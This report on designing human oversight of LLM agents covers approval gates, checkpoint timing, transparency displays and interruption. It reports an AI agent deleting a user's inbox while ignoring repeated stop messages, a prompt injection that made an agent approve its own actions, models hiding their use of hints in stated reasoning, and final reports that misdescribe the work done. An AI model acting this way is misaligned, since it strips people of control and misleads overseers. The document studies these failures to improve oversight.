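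Writing all this down takes time, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the overhead of careful delegation can exceed the value of a short, low-risk task. The agreement is easier to justify if the manager saves it and reuses it next year, much as an operator calls a predefined play.

### When the agent is the wrong party for the job

A human assistant might read this agreement and suggest a different one. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts that protect both parties and allow renegotiation when circumstances change. They also warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge, modify or reject a request, because models tend to flatter users and follow instructions. They think agents should be able to recognize when a request breaks no rule but is doubtful enough in context to question.

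Parts of this already exist. In the Contract Net Protocol, from 1980, one program announces a task and others bid for it according to their capabilities. The Playbook's software reports when it can't complete a plan. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked users to take over when it lacked the password or payment details a site needed, and OpenAI trained it to decline some tasks, including banking transactions.

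An agent has more trouble recognizing a step that it could do but the manager would do better. Suppose a hotel might take $1,000 off its price. An email from the agent has a 20 percent chance of getting the discount, while a call from the manager, who has booked there for years, has a 60 percent chance and takes 15 minutes. Handing over the step is worth $400 on average, so the agent should suggest it unless the manager's 15 minutes are worth more. Programs in the Contract Net can make this kind of comparison because each one submits a bid, but the manager submits none, so the agent would have to estimate both chances itself. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An agent that put its own chance at 60 percent would not suggest the call.

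## Deciding when the agent must stop for approval

An agent that overestimates its chances of success will often carry on when it should ask for help, so the office manager can't let it decide every stop for itself. An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. The manager could require approval at every step, at only some steps, or not at all until reviewing the finished job.

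Suppose that arranging the staff meeting takes 30 steps and the agent has an independent 2 percent chance of getting each one wrong. The chance of a run without errors is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 percent. A manager who checks only at the end will find a mistake almost half the time, often after the agent has based other steps on it. Checking every step would catch each mistake immediately, but at a minute per check it would take half an hour, and nearly all the checks would find nothing. If the manager checks after every ten steps, each group of ten has an 82 percent chance of being error-free, and an error affects at most ten steps before the manager catches it.

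### Checks that save time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how people deal with such errors by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed a pattern of confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then told the agent what to change and waited while it redid the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

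Horvitz's rule for asking or acting treats each decision separately, but in a long task an early error spoils later steps. Zhou and colleagues therefore worked out the best positions for all the checks together. Their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

T[i, j] = c(j) + P(i, j) × V[j] + Σ F(m) × (D + x(m) + R + V[m − 1])

- T[i, j] is the expected time to finish the task if the user has verified everything up to step i and next checks after step j.
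- c(j) is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step j.
- P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right.
- V[j] is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, with later checks in the best places. It is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.
- F(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j.
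- D is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, x(m) is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.

The formula omits the time the agent takes to do each step for the first time, which is the same wherever the checks are.

As an example, take a two-step job in which the agent picks a venue and then plans everyone's travel to it. Each step has a 90 percent chance of being right. The manager needs one minute to confirm a result, one to inspect a step and one to explain a correction, and the agent needs 15 minutes to redo a step. The calculation works backwards from the end:

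- After a verified first step, only the final check remains. V[1] = 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 15 + V[1]), which gives 3 minutes.
- With a check after step 1, T[0, 1] = 1 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 15 + V[0]).
- With no check until step 2, T[0, 2] = 1 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 30 + V[0]) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 15 + 3).

V[0] is the smaller of the last two results, and it appears on both sides of the equation because the agent may get a corrected step wrong again. Solving gives 6.0 minutes with the early check and about 6.7 without it. If the agent could redo a step in 6 minutes, the results would be 4.0 and 3.8, and a single check at the end would be better. The early check becomes worthwhile when a step takes more than about 8 minutes to redo.

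The agent's reliability matters just as much. In a simulated 16-step task, the formula placed a check after nearly every step when the agent was right at most 70 percent of the time, and a single check at the end when it was right 99 percent of the time. When only some steps were unreliable, the checks clustered around those steps.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the method on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person did every kind of task once with the intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81 percent) preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early and about 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle,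 but increased it by 4.5 percent when the agent went wrong late.

The average probably overstates the time saved in ordinary use. Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error, and the comparison of times appears to cover only those six. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and extra checks only lengthen those runs. Waiting for the agent also made up 78 percent of the total time, so a manager who does other work in the meantime has less to gain. The number of checks mattered more than their exact positions. In simulations, about as many checks placed at random points did almost as well as the calculated ones.

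The formula also assumes that a person who looks at a wrong step will recognize the error. In the study of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings, where it was debatable whether choosing a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport was a mistake.

### Stopping before actions with consequences

Zhou and colleagues' formula counts only time, so it ignores losses such as a nonrefundable deposit. They suggest that future versions include other losses and require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is. Their experiment, however, tested checks on work the agent had already done.

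Magentic-UI, by Mozannar and colleagues, uses action guards to decide when the agent must stop for approval. Developers label each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without approval because scrolling is never irreversible, but the user must approve every file upload because uploading always is. Clicking a button might be irreversible, since the button could open a menu or place an order, so a second language model judges whether each click needs approval.

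The twelve people who tried the system mostly wanted approval gates before payments and other high-risk actions. Half thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, while two preferred more gates than were strictly needed. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. For example, a manager might want the agent to book the hotel but ask for a later checkout, which neither button allows.

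Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the system, including prompt injections, which hide instructions for the agent in web pages. None succeeded with the normal protections, which included the gates and sealed environments for the agent's browser and code. When the researchers switched the protections off, a prompt injection got the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions, which would make a gate useless.

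A gate that checks one action at a time can still miss a violation that builds up over several steps. Suppose the manager has told the agent to keep staff health information private. The agent copies replies about a pregnancy and a heart condition into a rooming list, and several steps later asks to send "rooms.xlsx" to the hotel. The manager has approved the hotel and the use of email, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains health information.

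Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a person needs to see to catch this. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
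|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the log screen, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the rooming list, the last screen would quote the manager's instruction about health information. It would also warn that the file contains details from staff replies, which the hotel would receive if the file were sent. The screen would link to the steps where the agent copied those details, and the manager would decide whether sending the file breaks the instruction.

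Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of combining that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see.

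The combined statement comes from a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files the agent made from which others. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, so the rooming list would still count as containing health information even if renamed. The monitor can also block actions by itself. In tests with two small models under attack, it cut the runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 110 to 13 out of 240. The agents completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 206 instead of 214 out of 240. The monitor treats missing records as a reason to block, so it stopped far more legitimate work when the researchers removed part of its information.

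Software can also try an action out before anyone approves it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that clears temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because it runs a script that differs between them. The paper's system, Caper, saves a copy of a sealed environment's state, then runs each command there with the network off. A language model compares the recorded effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the saved state. On tasks that hid the damage inside such scripts, harm occurred in 7.8 percent of cases with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 percent of the harmless versions of those tasks. But it can only undo changes inside the sealed environment, so it can't try out actions that take effect elsewhere, such as paying a hotel deposit.

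### Why people approve without reading

Even a well-designed approval gate fails if the person clicks "approve" without reading. Human factors researchers call this complacency, meaning that people monitor automation less closely than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, review the experiments and conclude that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. An office manager who gives an agent a job in order to do something else is usually in this situation. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Most approval requests are also harmless, so careful reading seldom turns up a problem.

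The best measurements of how people handle approval requests come from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove inattention. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

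Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. This model blocked 89 percent of the commands in the test. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, and the testers had little of their own to lose in the test environment. People may be more careful with their own files, though the decline over a session is consistent with research on complacency.

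Auto mode also makes mistakes. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorize the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

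scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports a much lower figure from a browser game, in which people missed one threat in three. Players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34 percent of the commands were threats. The players knew to look for threats and met them often, so the result is weak evidence of how often people miss threats at work. The differences between threats are more informative. Players missed 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive commands, but 64.7 percent of players missed a harmless-looking one called "npm run analyze", even though a log just above the request showed that it would send data to an outside server.

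Knowing about the risk doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was still 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43 percent among those who did not. Developers who inspected the exact code changes line by line were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without looking closely. The answers are self-reported and don't establish causation, but they suggest that people read more closely when they have something concrete to check.

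### Choosing gates for the staff meeting

The manager can choose the gates as follows:

1. List every action that affects anything outside the agent's own notes.
2. For each one, estimate the worst likely loss, and find out whether anyone can undo it and until when.
3. Replace irreversible actions with reversible ones where possible, such as a free room hold instead of a deposit, or a draft instead of a sent email.
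4. Let the agent take actions that are cheap and reversible, put a gate before those that are costly or hard to undo, and block anything the manager would never approve.
5. Add a check wherever many later steps depend on the work so far.
6. Combine requests that the manager can sensibly judge together.

| Action | If it goes wrong | Can the manager undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for venues and compare calendars | The agent wastes some time | There is nothing to undo | None |
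| Place a free hold on rooms | The hotel keeps rooms that nobody needs | Yes, and the hold lapses by itself | None |
| Settle the dates and venue | The agent plans travel to the wrong place | Yes, but someone has to redo the travel plans | Check before travel planning starts |
| Pay a nonrefundable deposit | The company loses thousands of dollars | No | Gate |
| Buy the first ten train tickets | Up to $800 goes on the wrong trains | Perhaps, for a fee | One gate for all ten |
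| Send the invitations | Thirty people rearrange their week | Only partly | Gate, showing the final text |
| Send staff health details to a hotel | Private information gets out | No | Block |

If all goes well, the manager has to stop and read four approval requests. The manager checks the dates and venue early, which is where Zhou and colleagues found the largest savings. The manager approves the ten tickets together because a single list shows their total cost and makes it easier to notice if one person is traveling on the wrong day. An agent that asked before every search and email would make dozens of requests, and the manager would probably read them less carefully by the time the deposit came up.

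The request for the deposit should give the manager something specific to check. It might read: "Pay $4,500 to the lake hotel for 30 rooms on the night of October 13. The hotel will not refund this. You said the $20,000 must include travel, and with this booking I expect the total to be $17,600." The harness should take the amount and the recipient from the payment call itself, because the agent's description of the payment could be wrong. It should ask for approval again if either changes after the manager approves. The manager may still approve the request without reading it, so the company card should have a limit of $20,000 that the agent cannot raise.

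## Showing what the agent is doing and why

The agent works alone between approval requests. After an hour away, the office manager may find that it has looked at dozens of hotels and sent several emails, and will need some way to tell whether the work is going well. Shively's principles included transparency for this reason, and a group at the US Army Research Laboratory worked out what a display should contain to make an agent transparent.

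### Three levels of transparency

The Army researchers started from situation awareness. Mica Endsley had divided it in 1995 into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, matched each of these to a kind of information that an agent's display can give:

- Level 1: the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
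- Level 2: its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3: the results it predicts, the chance of success, and how uncertain those predictions are.

In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one before, but a display can skip levels. Someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Transparency is meant to help people accept an agent's good suggestions and override its bad ones. Chen and colleagues did not expect it to increase trust, because people should trust an agent less if the display reveals that it is unreliable. They expected workload to rise, because people would have more to read.

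*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on college students directing several uncrewed vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each student did eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report, that the student had also received. The table shows how often students made the right choice. Its figures come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defense review, except those for the basic display, which are calculated from the differences the review reports.

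| Display | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

For every eight missions, students made about 5.4 right choices with the basic display, 6.4 when it also gave reasons, and 6.9 when it gave both reasons and uncertainty. Reasons helped with both right and wrong recommendations. Uncertainty helped almost entirely with wrong ones, probably because a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" prompted students to look again. Workload and response time did not rise, though Chen and colleagues had expected them to.

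Later experiments gave less consistent results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a replication in which people again chose best with the fullest display, but took longer to decide. In another experiment, people guided a convoy with help from an agent that recommended route changes. Adding a reason ("dense fog ahead") made them less likely to accept bad recommendations. When the display also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), which was hard to interpret, they did about as badly as with no reason. In a third experiment, people monitored a robot that carried a squad's supplies. Predictions helped them understand and anticipate the robot, but information about uncertainty did not help further.

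Bhaskara concluded from five such studies that showing the agent's reasons tends to help, while further detail sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Workload stayed about the same in all three studies that measured it. A designer can conclude from this that the extra information has to bear on the choice the person is making, but not that every display needs all three levels.

### What current agents show

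An LLM agent has features that correspond to the three levels, though developers supply them very unevenly.

| Level | Agent feature | In the staff meeting | In current agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress list and activity log | "Waiting for quotes from three hotels" | Common |
| 2 | Displayed reasoning | "The lake hotel can sleep everyone, so the group stays together" | Common, often shortened |
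| 3 | Forecast of results | "I expect a total of $17,600, but eight rooms are still unconfirmed" | Apparently rare |

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, shows its current activity and its progress through the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents typically display planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. All of these belong to level 1 or 2. A plan preview belongs to level 1 because it lists what the agent intends to do, not how it expects things to turn out.

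Advice to developers has the same gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things an agent's interface should show: what the agent is doing, why, with which tools, where the user should intervene, and whether the user can undo an action. None of these covers what the agent expects to happen. The sample of systems and guides is small, so it supports only a cautious conclusion that level 3 is rare.

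Forecasts are harder to provide than logs. NASA's designers could use probabilities that their software calculated. A language model can write "80 percent sure", but that figure is itself generated text, and its meaning may be unclear. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates uncertainty about the world, about the consequences of an action and about the agent's own reasoning, and points out that even a well-calibrated probability is little use to someone who can't tell which of these it concerns. If the agent says it is 80 percent sure of the lake hotel, the doubt could be about whether the rooms are free, whether the deposit is refundable or whether the agent has understood the manager's request. A sentence that states the doubt and its consequence is more useful: "The hotel has not confirmed eight of the rooms. If it can't, I will have to change the dates."

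Some forecasts need no judgment from the model. For example, the harness can add the payments already made to the quotes received and show how close the total is to $20,000. Forecasts may also affect how people see their own part in a decision. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, found signs that people took on more moral responsibility in sensitive situations when an agent explained the possible consequences.

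### Whether the reasons are the real ones

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the information shown to support a recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. NASA's route planner displayed factors it really used, and an operator who doubted a factor could test it by changing its weight.

The same model that chooses an LLM agent's actions also writes its explanations for them. The model often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. Doing so can improve the result, but the text may omit some of what influenced the action. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's output.

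A common test of faithfulness is to put a hint in a question and see whether the model's answer changes to match it. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and the written reasoning ought to mention it. A group led by Chen ran this test on reasoning models in 2025. When the models used a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time, according to *Mind the GAP* (2026) and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes other tests in which models given a correct answer as a hint invented a derivation that led to it.

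The same thing could happen with the staff meeting. The agent might write that it chose the lake hotel for its price and meeting rooms, when the deciding factor was that the hotel came first in the search results. The stated reasons could all be true of the hotel, so checking them would not reveal the problem. The manager would have to see the other hotels' prices and meeting rooms to notice that one farther down the list was better.

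Hint tests, however, may understate how faithful a model's reasoning is on long tasks, because a model that has been handed an answer has little need to reason its way to one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* puts errors into the written reasoning, measures their effect on what follows, and finds that how much the text matters depends on the difficulty of the task. An agent working out connections for 30 travelers therefore probably depends more on its written steps than an agent choosing between two hotels does. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models.

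*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used simulated poker to test separately whether agents carry out the decisions they state and whether those decisions follow from their stated reasoning. When agents put their decision on a labeled line, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against it only 0.7 percent of the time, DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 1.8 percent. Software that searched the free text for a decision had put the mismatch at 22 to 26 percent for two of these models, largely because it counted options they had mentioned and rejected.

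The link between the agents' stated reasons and their decisions was weaker. Wang had agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, a rule for using these numbers, and a decision. In one case, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42 percent and the break-even point at 16.7 percent. Its rule was to raise when the gap exceeded 5 percentage points, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplied rules like this made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8 percent of DeepSeek's. In Haiku's case, 99.5 percent of them were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of its decisions.

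Poker decisions are short and the models were not the strongest available, so the exact rates may not carry over to an agent arranging a meeting. Still, the results suggest that a display should treat the two steps differently. The manager can take "I will book the lake hotel" as a fairly good guide to the agent's next action, but should check the reasons behind it. A rule that can be calculated, such as the spending limit, belongs in the harness.

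Changing one of those reasons and running the agent again is a weaker test than it was with NASA's planner, because two runs can differ by chance. A different hotel in the second run would not prove that the reason mattered.

### Histories too long to read

An activity log avoids some of these problems if the harness records each tool call as it happens, but a log of several hundred calls is a lot to read. Some displays also look like logs but aren't records of this kind. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, whose displayed history consists largely of text about the agent's actions. In one run, this text listed three items added to a shopping cart when the browser had added two, and the participant believed it. Participants found the history wordy. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 gave a wrong result.

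Magentic-UI already let users collapse groups of actions under short summaries, so hiding detail was not enough. Agents also write a final report, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the recorded actions in real coding sessions from a collection of 5,851. The reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the record. Reports covered no more or less of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, so their coverage could not be used to identify those sessions.

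A good summary leaves things out, and the method exaggerates how much the reports omitted because it matched each claim to at most one action. "I compared twelve hotels" would count as covering one search. More worryingly, the further the agents had departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. An agent that had split the staff between a hotel and an inn might report that it had reserved rooms for 30 people, as planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how often reports were false, because their automated check accepted many claims that a person reading the same record rejected.

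Better organization makes an agent's history quicker to search. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) puts reasoning, tool calls, a timeline and the agent's files in separate views. Eight people answered questions about finished runs in an average of 90 seconds each, compared with 145 seconds in an existing viewer, and reported less mental effort. Accuracy was 93 percent, compared with 80 percent in the existing viewer, though part of that gap comes from one participant who scored 50 percent with the existing viewer. Participants had to find facts, which is easier than noticing an error nobody has pointed out.

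Studies that did ask people to find errors got mixed results with diagrams. Wu and colleagues showed finished runs as a graph in which users could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. The 20 participants judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65 percent) and in 7 of 23 with only the chat, its progress list and the results (30 percent). Every run contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent, and the study can't show whether the graph also led people to reject good work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a flowchart, a version built around citations, and a list of the task's requirements. People found the most errors with the list of requirements and the fewest with the flowchart.

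The difference may come from how people used the diagram. In Wu and colleagues' study, people succeeded mainly when they compared several sources, such as the prompt, a step's input and its output. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A tidy diagram can encourage that mistake unless it directs people to the evidence.

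Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined their designs into an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer display could therefore save the manager time but also make them less likely to question a mistake about the budget.

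Another remedy is to pick out the decisions that need attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether software can do this in coding sessions, using cases where a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data the user needed while cleaning up. The software is given only the record from before the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it. This is close to the help with managing attention that Klein and colleagues wanted from a teammate.

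For the staff meeting, a change report could apply that idea each time the manager returns:

- Changed: the 8:10 train sold out, so six people now leave at 7:15.
- Assumed: nobody minds leaving home before seven.
- Spent: $4,500. Expected total: $17,900, up from $17,600.
- Unresolved: two people have not answered about food.

The harness can take the spending and the train times from its own records and link each line to the tool call it came from. The model has to supply the assumption, and it may leave out the one that matters. So the manager should still open a few of the links, especially before approving something expensive.

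### What the agent can see of the person

A machine can also show what it understands about the person it works with, which Lyons called "robot-of-human" transparency in 2013. In Bhaskara's account, the machine conveys its understanding of who is responsible for what, and of the person's mental, emotional and physical state. For example, it might detect that an operator is tired and raise an alert or recommend that the automation do more.

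The Army researchers later added communication from person to agent to their model, so that each shares its goals, reasoning and predictions with the other. The supply robot in their experiments displayed what it inferred its human squad was doing, which let people see when it was wrong. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* reports that far fewer studies have examined communication from person to agent than the reverse, and that agents are worse than people at recognizing when someone needs information but hasn't asked for it.

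LLM agents understand what people write far better than those earlier systems did, but they receive little other information about the person. The staff meeting agent can read the manager's messages, edits and approvals, as well as the calendar. The harness could also record how long the manager looked at an approval request, whether they opened the log, and how many other agents were waiting for them. AgentGUI passes on the user's messages and changes to the task, but its published description includes no measure of the user's workload. Horvitz's LookOut was designed in 1999 to account for the user's attention before interrupting.

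Even a count of requests would be useful, since people in Anthropic's test refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. An agent that had already interrupted the manager many times could combine its routine questions into one message or wait until the calendar showed a free half hour. It could also tell the manager what guess it was acting on: "You seem to be in meetings until noon, so I am holding two questions."

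Such signals are easy to misread. A two-second approval may come from a manager who has stopped reading or from one who knows the hotel well, so it should not lead the agent to ask for fewer approvals of costly actions. At most, the agent should make the next important request stand out. An employer could also obtain records of a manager's attention and use them to judge the manager's work. Counting requests and checking the calendar would be enough for the agent to hold its two questions until noon, and both intrude much less than tracking where someone looks.

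## Interrupting, redirecting and taking over

Suppose the change report tells the office manager that six people now have to leave home before seven, and the manager would rather move the meeting by a week. The agent is still buying train tickets. A button marked "stop" could mean any of four operations:

- Pause: the agent stops acting but keeps its work, so that it can continue later.
- Redirect: the agent carries on with a changed goal, limit or plan.
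- Take over: the manager does part of the work directly, and may then hand it back.
- Undo: the agent reverses something it has already done.

Interruptible execution means running a task so that a person can pause it, redirect it or take it over without losing sound work. Undo is separate, because stopping an agent does not reverse actions it has already completed, such as buying tickets.

### What the software has to do

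Before pausing, the harness has to deal with the action in progress. It can cancel a hotel search at any moment, since a search changes nothing outside the agent. But if it drops the connection after sending a payment, it has no confirmation of whether the hotel charged the card, and a second attempt could pay twice. It should let the payment finish, or check the hotel's records before doing anything else.

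The harness then saves the plan, the finished steps, the result of the last action and any pending approvals. It should store the manager's limits separately from the conversation, because a summary of a long context can drop them.

To redirect the agent, the software must also give the model the new instruction and work out which finished steps still hold. If the manager moves the meeting from October 13 to October 20, the answer differs from step to step:

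| Finished step | Does it still hold? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Collected food requirements | Yes | Nothing |
| Listed venues with 30 beds | Partly | Checks which have rooms on the new date |
| Paid the lake hotel's deposit | Perhaps | Asks the hotel to move the booking |
| Bought ten train tickets | No | Finds out what a change would cost |

The agent should secure 30 rooms for October 20 before it gives up the old ones or changes any trains. It also needs fresh approval for the new tickets.

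Undoing an agent's action rarely reverses it exactly. A harness can restore a file from a saved copy, but canceling a train ticket is a new action that may cost money or fail. An undo button should therefore show what it can reverse and how much that would cost.

### Taking over and handing back

Magentic-UI displays a live browser beside the conversation, and both the user and the agent can operate it. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an employee watching the agent book a shuttle to work wants a different seat. As soon as the employee intervenes in the browser, the agent gives up control. The interface displays a notice that the employee is in control, with a request to tell the agent about any changes. The employee picks the seat and resumes the run. Users can also step in to complete a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

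Handing control back to the agent is harder than taking it over, because a user in a hurry may forget to describe what they changed. If the manager takes over a booking form, switches to a cheaper nonrefundable rate and presses resume, the agent may continue as though it could still cancel the rooms. The harness could compare the page before and after the takeover and add the differences to the agent's context.

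Research agents have usually offered less control. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a pattern it calls "input-wait-output", in which users submit a question and typically wait 5 to 30 minutes for a report while early errors compound. The paper's system, Deep Cognition, displays its search strategies and reasoning as it works. Users can pause it at any moment, question a single claim or change the focus of the research, and the system then revises the existing report.

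In Ye and colleagues' user evaluation, Deep Cognition beat the strongest competing system by 20.7 percent on interruptibility, 27.7 percent on ease of collaboration and 8.8 percent on whether the results were worth the effort. The higher interruptibility score is unsurprising, since the competing systems make users wait. The gain on whether the results were worth the effort is more informative, but it is the smallest of the six gains they highlight. They also report gains of 31.8 to 50.0 percentage points over competing systems on difficult research problems, though some of that improvement may come from the knowledge of the expert users who took part in the experiments.

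### Messages sent while the agent works

Some agents accept ordinary messages during a run. OpenClaw, an agent that people can instruct through messaging apps, has several settings for handling them. In "steer" mode, now the default, the harness adds the message to the context before it next runs the model. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the harness first waits for the current round of tool calls to finish. In "followup" mode, messages wait until the whole run ends. In "collect" mode, they also wait until then, but the harness combines them into one.

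OpenClaw can also run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own command for steering. Codex rejects new instructions while it is reviewing code or performing a user-requested compaction, which summarizes a long context to make room. In those cases OpenClaw holds the message until the run ends.

A steering message can redirect an agent but is not a reliable way to pause one. The model may misread or ignore the message, or a single tool call may run a whole loop before the message reaches the model. If the agent runs a short program that emails all 30 staff, the message "wait, wrong date" will reach the model only after all the emails have been sent.

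### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found that such messages can give little control. She had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one. Willison quotes her instruction: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost her instruction in the process. She had given the instruction in the main chat, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* points out that compaction was likely to drop it from there eventually. The agent began deleting emails without asking.

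At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent went on running commands to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. One command included a comment to keep looping until all the old mail was gone.

Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026, *Fortune*). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the agent's processes on the computer itself and lost hundreds of emails. She called it a "rookie mistake".

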